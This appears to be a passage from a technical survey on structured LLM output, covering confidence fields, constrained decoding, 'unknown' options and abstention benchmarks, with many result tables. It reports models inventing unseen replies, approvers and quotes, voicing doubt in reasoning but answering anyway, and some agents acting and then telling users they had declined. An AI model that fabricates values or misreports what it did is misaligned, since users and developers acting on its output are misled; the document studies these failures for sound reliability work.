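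A developer who wants numbers in a schema can at least ask for more than one. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had models report two, in this order:

```
request_uncertainty : 0 to 1    // 0: fully specified;  0.5: a preference is missing;  1: critical details missing
action              : ...
confidence          : 0 to 1    // will this action help complete the task?
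```

The first field comes before the action so it can influence the choice. If its value reaches a threshold, normally 0.5, the action becomes a request for clarification. A single confidence field would give the same low number for an unclear request and a difficult task.

Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, removing important details from half of them. The measure was F1, which is high only if an agent asks in most of the unclear cases and rarely in the clear ones. On the household tasks, the two-field agents scored 73 percent higher on average than agents with one confidence field, and 36 percent higher than agents that also kept their earlier confidence reports in memory.

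The best threshold varied a great deal between models, as these F1 scores for the household tasks show:

| Model | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.735 | 0.638 | 0.071 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.707 | 0.722 | 0.878 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.681 | 0.667 | 0.457 |

At a threshold of 0.75, GPT-5.1 produced clarifying questions for only 4 percent of the unclear tasks, while DeepSeek had its best results there. A team that switches models without adjusting the threshold could lose nearly all its clarifying questions, and a type checker would not detect the loss.

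The extra fields also seem to divert the models' reasoning from the task. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, task success fell from 28.6 percent with one confidence field to 27.0 percent with two. In some failed runs, most of the agent's reasoning was about whether the request was clear, and little was about the task.

Matsnev's results confirm that stated confidence tends to be too high, with GPT-5.1's exceeding its success rate on all five benchmarks. They also show that a poor signal can score well. On the original household tasks, multiplying the confidences of all steps predicted failure with an AUROC of at least 0.90. Multiplying random numbers instead did about as well, because failed runs were longer and the product of more numbers below 1 is smaller.

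### Turning a number into a case

Supporters of typed interfaces reply that a number is easy to ignore. The following program compiles, and the payment goes out:

```
reply = { "order_id": "48213", "confidence": 0.41 }
issue_refund(reply.order_id, 84, approval)           // nothing reads the confidence
```

If the reply were a sum type, the programmer would have to write a branch for the doubtful case. Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in robot agents that went ahead despite physical uncertainty. They note that such a model may well produce a useful warning that the part that chooses actions doesn't use. A high confidence score also isn't evidence, since a model can attach a confidence of 0.95 to an invented approver. The evidence grades in Ren's table-reading system, by contrast, depend on a record.

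The two approaches fit together if code turns the number into a case before anything else can use the answer:

```
Decision = Act(order: OrderId)
         | Ask(candidates: List<OrderId>)
         | Unknown(reason: Text)

decide : Measured<OrderId> -> Decision
```

`Measured` is an abstract type that holds the candidates and their probabilities, and only `decide` can access them. `issue_refund` requires an `OrderId`, so the compiler rejects a program that skips the decision. `Uncertain<T>` gives similar protection, because an `Uncertain<Int>` isn't an `Int`. The probabilities should come from a method the shop has tested on its own tickets. Token probabilities taken after masking are unsuitable, because renormalization can raise a 6 percent probability to 60 percent.

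The threshold can follow from costs, under a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Suppose a refund on the wrong order loses the full 84 dollars, and asking an employee costs 4 dollars of working time. Acting is worthwhile if its expected loss is no larger than the cost of asking:

```
(1 - p) × 84 <= 4     so     p >= 0.952
```

For a 10-dollar order, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.6. If employees pick the wrong order 3 percent of the time, asking about the 84-dollar refund costs 4 + 0.03 × 84 = 6.52 dollars on average, and the threshold drops to 0.922. A single cutoff written into the prompt couldn't adjust for order value or employee error.

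Some designs use two thresholds in a row. In one that Lin and colleagues describe, the system answers directly if the estimated risk is low enough. Otherwise it retrieves more evidence, then answers if the new risk is below a second threshold and abstains if it isn't. The designers calibrate both thresholds together because the second stage receives only the cases that were too hard for the first.

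The decision to intervene should depend on more than the probability of failure. Lin and colleagues recommend estimating the benefit of intervening, which is the expected result with the intervention minus the expected result without it. A draft reply and a bank transfer might each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong. An employee can correct the draft any time before sending it, but a question about the transfer helps only before the money leaves. The check therefore belongs immediately before the payment, where the agents in Lin and colleagues' tests were most overconfident.

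Under the cost rule, a refund of 8,400 dollars requires a probability above 0.9995, or less than one error in 2,100 cases. To be 95 percent confident that its model is this reliable, the shop would need about 6,300 comparable past cases without an error. Few shops have enough large refunds on record to check calibration this closely, so the code should require a recorded approval for these refunds, whatever the model's confidence.

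## Does a valid output tend to be a correct one?

The evidence is against assuming that a valid output is probably correct, because the best models return valid JSON almost every time and still get many of the values wrong. A program therefore can't safely act on a reply just because it fits the schema. Enforcing a schema can also make answers worse. Some models answer as well with certain schemas as without them, but researchers have measured large losses with small models and with schemas that leave no room for working out the answer.

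### Valid JSON, wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extract facts from documents. Each task consists of a text, a question and a schema. The texts are 5,000 sets of Wikipedia paragraphs and transcripts of 209 scanned pages and 115 recorded meetings, so the results don't depend on how well a model handles images or sound.

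One task asks whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito have the same nationality. One paragraph describes Ashby as American, and another describes Ippolito as Italian. The reply must name both directors, give their nationalities, answer yes or no, and explain the reasoning, which makes six values. The main score counts exact matches:

```
value accuracy = values that match the reference exactly / values in the reference
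```

An invalid reply scores zero. Over all three sources combined, every model returned valid JSON more than 84 percent of the time, but none got more than 80.4 percent of the values right. The table gives the share of valid replies, then the value accuracy:

| Model | Wikipedia text | Scanned pages | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% / 82.5% | 92.0% / 54.6% | 86.9% / 18.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% / 83.0% | 84.9% / 57.5% | 90.4% / 21.9% |
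| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% / 80.9% | 88.7% / 46.6% | 95.6% / 20.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.3% / 82.2% | 78.6% / 55.9% | 86.0% / 23.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% / 79.8% | 99.5% / 67.2% | 77.3% / 17.8% |

GPT-5.4 almost always followed the schema on Wikipedia text, but fewer than half of its replies there matched the reference completely. Validity is also a poor guide to choosing a model. On the meetings, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B returned valid JSON 99.1 percent of the time but got 15.2 percent of the values right. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned valid JSON less often but had the highest accuracy of any model.

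Exact matching makes the models look worse than they are. "United States" instead of "American" counts as wrong, and so does a correct list in a different order. Under the formula, an explanation in different words is also wrong, so a reply that gets every fact about the two directors right could score five out of six. GPT-5.4 scores 88.7 percent on Wikipedia text under a softer measure that gives credit for shared words. Singh and colleagues also turned reasoning off where they could, and some models might do better with it on. But some of the errors would be wrong under any scoring rule. In one meeting, a team set the target market for a product at "15 to 35 years", and a model returned "25 to 35".

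### When the schema is large

Ferguson and colleagues' test used longer documents and larger schemas. It covered credit agreements, research papers, résumés, sports results and the 369-field financial schema, for which no model produced valid output. Of 210 attempts, 51 percent produced valid output, and 72.9 percent of the fields in those outputs were correct. The sports schema had the highest validity, at 90 percent, but only 12.5 percent of its fields passed, partly because the scoring fails a whole list of athletes if its nested structure is wrong.

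Ferguson and colleagues then repeated all 210 attempts with the providers' own structured output modes, which should have made more replies valid. Instead, validity fell to 37 percent, mostly because every provider rejected the résumé schema outright. Models had filled in that schema validly in 26 of 42 attempts when it was only part of the prompt. Excluding the résumés, validity fell from 48 to 46 percent.

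The structured mode raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. GPT-5's share of correct fields fell from 86.9 to 70.0 percent on credit agreements, while GPT-5.2's rose from 6.2 to 51.0 percent on research papers, where it had often returned nothing without the structured mode.

Ferguson and colleagues suggest that full enforcement can hurt because it leaves "no room for graceful degradation". Without enforcement, a model that struggles with one part of a schema can skip it, write null, or simplify the structure, and still give the rest of its answer. With enforcement, it must write every mandatory field where the schema puts it. If it nears its output limit in the middle of a long list, it can't drop the remaining fields and finish, so the reply breaks off and the program gets nothing usable. They didn't test this explanation separately. If it is right, nullable fields would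 restore some flexibility, and splitting a large schema into several small ones might too.

### The second call that never came

Enforcing a schema removes exactly the errors that the schema forbids. In Chavan's test of five small models, for example, two models wrote receipt prices as text but had read them correctly, so enforcement raised their accuracy on that task from 0 to 100 percent.

Another task required two function calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, and enforcing the format didn't change this because the schema accepted a list containing a single call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls when XGrammar enforced the format. The body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", but it received full marks because the scoring only checked that the required arguments were there.

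Chavan's study is too small to support its conclusion that enforcement leaves a gap in accuracy that depends on model size. It ran 14 tasks once each, so a single task can move a model's average by 7 percentage points. Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest average under XGrammar, 94.3 percent, and the missing email is enough to account for the shortfall.

### The argument over reasoning

The dispute over whether formats make models reason worse began with Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, who tested five models of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their scores fell as the format became stricter:

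| Model | Plain text | JSON, no set fields | JSON, fields specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, models often did at least as well in JSON as in plain text, probably because JSON limited the answers they could give.

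The order of the fields explains some of the losses. One task was to join the last letters of several names. In JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. Because a model generates text from beginning to end, it produced the answer before writing out any reasoning.

Kurt published the main rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, on the blog of .txt (dottxt) in November 2024. Kurt objected that the prompts weren't comparable. The plain-text prompt described the expected answer format, while one of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without identifying the tool or mentioning JSON or any field names.

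Kurt's other objection concerned parsing. Tam and colleagues had used a second model to find the answer in each reply. On one set of recorded plain-text replies, a strict search for the requested wording found a correct answer in 35 percent, and the second model found one in 57 percent. The plain-text scores therefore included replies that a simple program couldn't have read. (A more flexible search pattern found 61 percent, so the second model wasn't essential.)

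Kurt reran three of the reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts:

| Task | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt's employer sells structured generation, and the reported gains are small. The 4-point difference on the last-letter task amounts to six questions. The results are better evidence that enforcement needn't hurt accuracy than that it improves it. Kurt's schema also put a reasoning field first, which avoids the problem seen with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

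Tam and colleagues later tested OpenAI's schema enforcement with GPT-4o-mini and found much smaller effects than with the older models. With the schema enforced, GPT-4o-mini scored 91.7 percent on school mathematics, compared with 94.6 percent in plain text, but it scored 3 points higher than in plain text on the last-letters task. Rewording the prompt changed the scores by about as much.

### A 30-minute meeting booked for three hours

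Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, avoided the problem of unequal prompts by requesting the same JSON object with and without enforcement. In one test, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every reply was valid in both conditions, but the share of correct entries was 91.5 percent without enforcement and 48.0 percent with it.

In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model produced an entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic but a duration of 180 minutes. A calendar program would accept this entry. Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration. Such a narrow error may come from how this model and decoding engine handle one number rather than from a general loss of reasoning.

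Ray's main test is broader. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters solved simple puzzles under an enforced schema that had a field for the answer but none for the reasoning.

| Outcome | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, valid or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

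The third row shows that enforcement slightly reduced the number of answers a program could use. It also made failures harder to detect. Without enforcement, 38.5 percent of the replies were visibly broken, so a program could have retried or asked a person. With enforcement, nearly all the failures looked like successes. For software that acts on what it receives, these hidden failures are worse than the small loss in usable answers.

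The effect varied by model. SmolLM2-1.7B gave more right answers with enforcement, because the JSON it wrote unaided was so poor.

### Write freely, then format

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, explain such losses with the quantity Z, the share of the model's probability that remains after masking. They measure how far masking moves the model from its own distribution at each step:

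```
distortion at one step = log(1 / Z)
total distortion       = the expected sum of log(1 / Z) over all steps
```

With natural logarithms, a step with Z = 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with Z = 0.01 adds 4.6. The largest distortions tend to come at the start, when the mask requires an opening brace but the model would have begun a sentence. Every later token then follows a beginning the model would rarely have written.

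In one example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only `{"answer": ...}`. It returned 27, the result of the first step, 81 ÷ 3. The correct answer is 14.

Z depends on the text that the model has already read, so Reddy and colleagues change that text. Their method, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, has two steps:

1. The model answers the question in free text, without a mask.
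2. The same model or a smaller one reads the question and the draft, and writes the JSON with the mask on.

By the second step, the answer is already in the prompt, and JSON is a likely continuation. In the example, the model's confidence in 14 rose to nearly 100 percent. The program can also generate several drafts and keep the one whose JSON needed the least distortion.

Reddy and colleagues counted an answer only if it was both valid and correct. On school mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 15.2 percent with ordinary masking and 39.0 percent with the method, while a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 86.4 to 95.2 percent. The method takes longer because the model writes the answer twice.

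### The prompt or the mask

To find out what causes the loss, Reddy and colleagues also tested the effects of the prompt and the mask separately on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their 14-billion-parameter model got 76.0 percent right with an ordinary prompt, 70.8 percent when the prompt described the schema, and 47.6 percent when the mask was also applied. They therefore attribute the loss to the mask.

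Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, reached the opposite conclusion using some of the same problems. In six open-weight models, which anyone can download, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered them by only a further 1.6.

The schemas probably explain the disagreement. Lee and colleagues' schema had a reasoning field before the answer, while the one that Reddy and colleagues illustrate has only an answer field. Without a mask, a model given the answer-only schema can still work through the problem in text before writing the JSON. The mask prevents that reasoning as well as the format errors.

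Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found the same pattern without any masking. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 17.0 percent when the prompt asked for only an answer in JSON, and 58.7 percent when the JSON also had a reasoning field. Forced tool calls, in which the model must reply with a function call, were just as damaging. GPT-4o-mini scored 10 percent with them and 60 percent in free text. Agent developers can avoid this by letting the model write text before the call.

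Lee and colleagues tested two ways of separating reasoning from formatting. Reformatting a free-text answer in a second request significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Letting the model think before its visible reply improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11.

### Where a loss remains

The table shows results for different kinds of models. The baseline is free text, except for the calendar and the meetings, where it is JSON without enforcement.

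| Model | Task | Baseline | With the format | Enforced? | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | calendar entries | 91.5% | 48.0% | yes | Ray |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MATH-500 | 76.0% | 47.6% | yes | Reddy and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500, with a reasoning field | 84.4% | 71.7% | yes | Lee and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MATH-500, with a reasoning field | 91.8% | 94.8% | yes | Lee and colleagues |
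| Claude Haiku 4.5 | hard mathematics, long schema | 88.7% | 52.5% | no | Fan |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | hard mathematics, long schema | 89.3% | 88.7% | no | Fan |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AIME competition problems | 96.2% | 91.0% | no | Fan |
| GPT-5.4 | values from meetings | 18.0% | 17.3% | yes | Singh and colleagues |

Fan's schema was much longer, which helps explain why the two results for Claude Haiku 4.5 differ. It required a restatement of the problem, the known values, an approach, and a check of every step. About half of Haiku's replies reached the 2,048-token limit before they were complete. With a limit of 8,192, its score recovered to 84.0 percent. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points with the same schema without ever reaching the limit, so running out of space isn't the only cause of lower scores.

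The evidence for the strongest models is thin. Opus 4.7 solved ten AIME problems only in free text and three only in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in its overall score narrowed to 2.3 points when it could generate reasoning first. The Sonnet result is also less reliable than it looks, because Sonnet scored 60 and 63 percent when Fan later repeated the test with the long schema. Fan attributes the discrepancy to a change in the service and kept the original figure. Fan also cites Yuan and colleagues, who found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

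Extraction seems to suffer less than mathematics, since the answer is already in the text. Singh and colleagues tried enforcement with three models on the meetings. It made two of them valid more often and GPT-5.4 less often. Dividing each model's value accuracy by its share of valid replies gives a rough accuracy for the valid replies alone:

| Model | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
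| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 24.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.7% | 21.4% |

Enforcement changed how many replies the program could read, but hardly changed how accurate they were.

### Four kinds of semantic error

The errors left in valid outputs fall into four groups. A value may be wrong, or it may be a real value that belongs to a different person or order. An item may be missing from the reply, or the model may have invented one. A schema can catch some errors of each kind:

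| Error | Example | Rule that could help | Error that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 180 minutes instead of 30 | a maximum of 120 | 60 minutes instead of 30 |
| Wrong entity | a stranger's order number | a list of this customer's orders | the wrong order from that list |
| Missing item | a search but no email | at least two calls | two searches |
| Invented item | "composer" added to a country singer's occupations | at most one occupation | "composer" as the only occupation |

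A fixed schema has to accept the right answer to every request, so it can exclude only values that would be wrong for all of them. A program can exclude somewhat more wrong values by building the schema for each request, as with the list of the customer's orders. But a rule that is too strict can also reject correct answers, as the rule about occupations would for a singer who really did compose.

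These rules have different effects when they are enforced during generation and when they are checked afterward. Suppose the schema limits a meeting to 120 minutes and the model is about to write 180 one digit at a time. A check on the finished reply rejects 180. A mask, which blocks invalid output as the model writes, allows the 1 and the 8 but blocks the 0, so the program receives a meeting of 18 minutes. Similarly, a mask that requires a second call can produce an email containing only list numbers. Rules meant to detect mistakes are therefore safer to check after generation.

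Missing and invented values also need separate counts. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish between an absent field, a null and a value. If the document contains a value but the model's output leaves out the field, the model has missed it. If the correct entry is null but the model gives a value, it has made that value up. A single accuracy score combines both errors, even though an invented approver can cause a payment to go out, while a missing one only delays it.

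### A test for current frontier models

The published results don't show whether enforcement harms the strongest current models. Most tests of masking used small models, and Fan's tests of larger ones didn't use masking. A better test would give a current model the same prompt with enforcement on and off, and compare both with free text. It would try each schema with and without a reasoning field, and set the token limit high enough that no reply is cut off.

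The tasks must also be hard enough to reveal a loss, but not so hard that the model fails either way. Opus 4.7 got 96 percent of the AIME problems right, so few problems were close to its limit. On a much harder exam, where it got 29 percent right, the format made no difference. A test would need about 275 problems, roughly twice as many as Fan used, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Fan measured on AIME. Repeating the test on different days would show whether a result like Sonnet's comes from the format or from the service.

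Mathematics answers are easy to check, but agents spend more of their time filling in arguments for tool calls, so the test should include tasks like Ray's calendar requests. It should count right answers, visible failures, and valid but wrong answers separately. Enforcement would be safe for such tasks if it reduced visible failures without increasing the number of valid but wrong answers.

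## Do models say "unknown" when the schema lets them?

Some models return "unknown" when the schema allows it, but most of the small models researchers have tested don't. A model that does so for one kind of document may not for another. An option type therefore prevents invented approvers only if the shop's own model picks the empty case when a ticket names no approver. An unknown option can also lead models to decline questions they could have answered.

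### A post with 12,400 likes and no replies

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) is the most direct test. It gave thirteen models inputs that don't contain the answer. One set had 40 social media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but not the text of the replies, and the models had to describe how people were reacting. Any specific description is invented, so a short program can score the JSON outputs without judging their quality.

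Each model answered in three formats: a few sentences of prose, a JSON schema in which every field accepted "insufficient_evidence" or null, and a schema that required a value in every field and had no unknown option. The schemas appeared only in the prompt, so a model could still break the format. The table shows how often the replies contained invented information, with 40 trials per cell (53 for Opus in JSON).

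| Model | Prose | JSON with an unknown option | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's results are the strongest evidence for including an "unknown" option. The model chose "unknown" every time the schema allowed it, but without that option it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen.

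The last column mostly measures how often the model follows the schema. Its sentiment field accepts only a fixed list of moods, with no unknown option, so any reply that fits the schema has to contain a made-up value. A score of 100 percent means the model always followed the format, and Haiku's zero means it refused in prose all 40 times. Haiku therefore made up values less often without an unknown option than with one. Opus refused in 39 of its 53 trials, while Sonnet followed the format nearly every time.

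Usman concludes that the form itself causes the inventions. The table supports this for GPT-5.5 and, to a lesser extent, for Gemma 4 E4B. But the other eight open models invented reactions in at least 82 percent of their prose replies, and Sonnet did so in 98 percent, so the form could not have made them invent reactions much more often. Usman also writes in the abstract that all nine open models ignore the unknown option, but Gemma 4 26B used it in 40 percent of trials and invented reactions less often with the form than in prose.

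Instructions in the prompt did little to make up for a bad schema. Usman told six models, in ten trials each, not to infer sentiment, and four filled in the schema's required fields as before. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, stopped inventing values altogether, but only by writing null in fields that didn't allow it.

The study has one author, covers two domains in English, and uses artificial inputs. Results in one domain also don't reliably predict results in the other. The second domain consists of 20 support tickets whose text reads "call audio not transcribed". GPT-5.5 behaved as it had with the posts, but Sonnet invented nothing in any format and refused the required schema all 20 times. Usman suggests that training may lead models to treat inventing a customer's words as worse than describing a crowd. The ticket schema also had a field for a word-for-word quote, which makes invention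 more obvious. When the tickets included a transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals depended on the missing evidence.

### An unknown option inside the grammar

Usman also reran the posts on five open models with constrained decoding, using a schema that allowed an unknown value. In 200 trials, the models never chose that value for the sentiment, the themes or the typical reaction, and chose it 12 times for the level of controversy. A typical reply among those 12 gave the sentiment as "positive", listed three themes, invented a quoted reaction, and marked the controversy as "insufficient_evidence".

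Usman's explanation is that the models avoid the option when choosing it would mean not giving an answer. A simpler one is that these five models, which had invented reactions in 82 to 100 percent of their prose replies, would have done so in any format. The test also left out Gemma 4 26B, the only open model that had used the option much, because of hardware limits, so it doesn't show how enforcement affects a model that does decline to answer.

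Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement* (not the Lee of *The Format Tax*), tested models that often did decline in free text. They had to pick one of ten tools for a request or answer "None", and half of the 400 questions had no suitable tool. The prompt offered "None" throughout, and the enforced grammar allowed only the ten tool names and "None". These are the results in English:

| Model | Correct "None", free text → enforced | Correct tool, free text → enforced |
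|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.0% → 35.5% | 26.0% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.0% → 50.5% | 33.8% → 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0% → 48.2% | 12.9% → 72.5% |

Enforcing the schema made the models better at naming a tool but worse at declining to name one, even though the schema always allowed "None". In Korean, correct refusals fell by 24.5 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and hardly changed for the other two.

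Renormalization can explain part of the loss. If a model would have begun its reply with "There is no suitable tool", the mask leaves it only eleven answers, ten of which are tools. Lee found that the share of probability blocked by the mask predicted which correct refusals would disappear, but only when that share was more than about half.

Even under enforcement, these small models chose "None" far more often than Usman's chose "insufficient_evidence". One likely reason is that Lee's prompts for the questions without a suitable tool contained two worked examples with the answer "None". A developer can easily add such examples to a prompt, though Lee didn't measure how much they help.

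### Where a disclaimer fits

On the untranscribed tickets, Usman scored GPT-5.5's replies to the required schema field by field:

| Field | Type | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| customer_sentiment | one value from a fixed list | 20 of 20 |
| main_complaints | list with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| representative_quote | free text | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 gave the mood as "frustrated", apparently because the ticket had high priority and the customer had been in touch three times before. In the quote field, which accepted free text, it wrote "no quote available", a disclaimer that the fixed list of moods didn't allow. Usman groups lists that require a minimum number of items with the fixed lists, but GPT-5.5 avoided inventing complaints in 17 of 20 trials, so the risk of invention is less clear for minimum-length lists. The result comes from one model and 20 tickets.

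Usman recommends that every required field with a fixed list of values include one for unknown. A script can check for this before anyone deploys the schema. If a program acts on the output, text fields need an unknown value too, because `issue_refund` would accept "no approver named" as a name.

Refusing in prose has its own cost. The program tries to parse the refusal as JSON and fails, just as it would with a garbled reply. It can't tell that the model was being honest, so it will probably retry, and each retry is another chance to invent something. On the tickets, Opus found a better way and returned JSON of its own design:

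```
{ "status": "insufficient_data", "reason": "..." }
```

Usman calls this a structured refusal. It still breaks the developer's schema, and constrained decoding would have blocked it. The developer can make it legal by adding it as an alternative:

```
Reply = Completed(mood: Mood, complaints: List<Text>, quote: Text)
      | CannotComplete(reason: Text)
```

The compiler then requires a branch for refusals. This works well when the whole document is useless, like a call without a transcript. If a ticket gives the order number but no approver, the approver field needs its own "unknown" option, because refusing the whole form would discard the order number.

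### Agents with a missing argument

An agent can usually reply in text instead of calling a tool, so the schema doesn't force it to invent an argument, but it may invent one anyway. In an example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user asks an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't say which company, and the agent adds Apple.

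*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models decline to act when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a conflicting record, so that the model should act in one and decline in the other. A model passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always acts or always declines scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of all pairs and 69.4 percent of those with a missing parameter.

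On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6 percent of the tasks that called for action and declined correctly on 59.1 percent of the others. Models with similar overall scores can differ a great deal on these two measures. Claude Opus 4.7 passed almost as many pairs as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it declined correctly on 79.0 percent of the tasks where it should have, compared with Gemini's 65.4 percent, while Gemini did better on the tasks that called for action. A shop that worries more about wrong payments than about delays would prefer Opus.

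The models declined about as often when a task would change something, such as sending money, as when it only asked for a report. In 17.8 percent of the runs that called for declining, the agent didn't act but didn't explain why either, which leaves the surrounding program with nothing to handle. In 2.6 percent, it acted and then told the user it had declined.

Agents also act when a record they need is missing. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) withheld such a record from three agents, and they still submitted the action in 20 to 23 of 43 cases. Giving them the relevant tool responses as a package lowered this to between 13 and 18 cases, with the clearest improvement for Qwen.

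What a tool returns also affects how often agents invent values. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents invented values in 35.2 percent of cases when a tool returned partial data, but in only 16.0 percent when it returned a denial with the same structure. This suggests that the shop's lookup function should return an explicit "no approval on record" rather than an order record with a blank field. Option types may therefore be useful in a model's inputs as well as its outputs.

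### More reasoning, fewer refusals

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that two models trained to reason before answering declined unanswerable questions 24 percent less, on average, than the models they were built from. It used more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, and the models responded in free text. One question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose, but leaves out the dog's weight. The reasoning versions did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects of their extra training. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

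These models are now old, but later studies had similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern across six model families. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 declined unsuitable robot instructions less often at higher reasoning levels.

The models often notice the gap and answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, counted both steps separately:

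| Model | Reasoning mentions the gap | Final answer declines |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% |

Most of the doubt in the reasoning did not appear in the answer, which is often the only part a program reads. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, then kept going, often by trying to solve the problem again.

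Newer models are better at declining in some families and worse in others. When Liu and colleagues compared successive versions within four model families, correct refusals rose by 13 points for Claude and 22 points for Gemini, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at declining.

### "Cerulean" as an answer

An unknown option is useful only if choosing it reflects doubt. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested this with 1,000 logic problems, each with a definite true-or-false answer. Three small commercial models answered them with and without "Unknown" as a third option. When "Unknown" was available, the models chose it for 34.5 percent of the problems, and their average accuracy fell by about 20 points.

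Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose the random word almost as often, with a difference of at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues also removed the option and reran the problems that the models had answered with "Unknown". The models got about 66 percent of these right. The researchers conclude that an extra option can trigger abstention whatever it is called, and that the models may be imitating abstention rather than expressing doubt.

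The random word is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the models apparently used it to express doubt. One wrote, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." An accuracy of 66 percent is also low for a choice between two answers, since a model could reach it by knowing only about a third of the answers and guessing the rest at random. Offering "Unknown" clearly makes models abstain more often, but they don't abstain at random. They chose it more often for problems with more steps, and far more often for problems that had no answer.

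The published averages also allow a comparison of right and wrong answers:

| Outcome | Without "Unknown" | With "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79.4% | 59.5% |
| Wrong | 20.6% | 6.0% |
| "Unknown" | not offered | 34.5% |

The option removed about 20 right answers and about 15 wrong ones per 100 problems. This lowers the score on a benchmark that counts right answers, but it would save the shop money. If a wrong refund costs 84 dollars and a question to an employee costs 4, the shop would avoid about 1,200 dollars in wrong refunds per 100 decisions and spend about 140 on questions.

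The models' explanations were less trustworthy than their abstentions. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether each "Unknown" reflected their own limits or a problem that nobody could solve. In at least 94.6 percent of cases, the models answered that the problem was unsolvable, although every problem had an answer. A program should therefore treat a reason such as `NotInDocument` as another guess. That reason can justify asking an employee who the approver is, but it doesn't show that the name is missing from the ticket.

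The effect was also much smaller in other settings. On ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers, the same models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4 percent of the time.

### Why training favours a guess

Training that rewards only correct answers makes guessing worthwhile. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, and that its best guess is correct with probability p:

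```
expected reward for answering = p
expected reward for declining = 0
```

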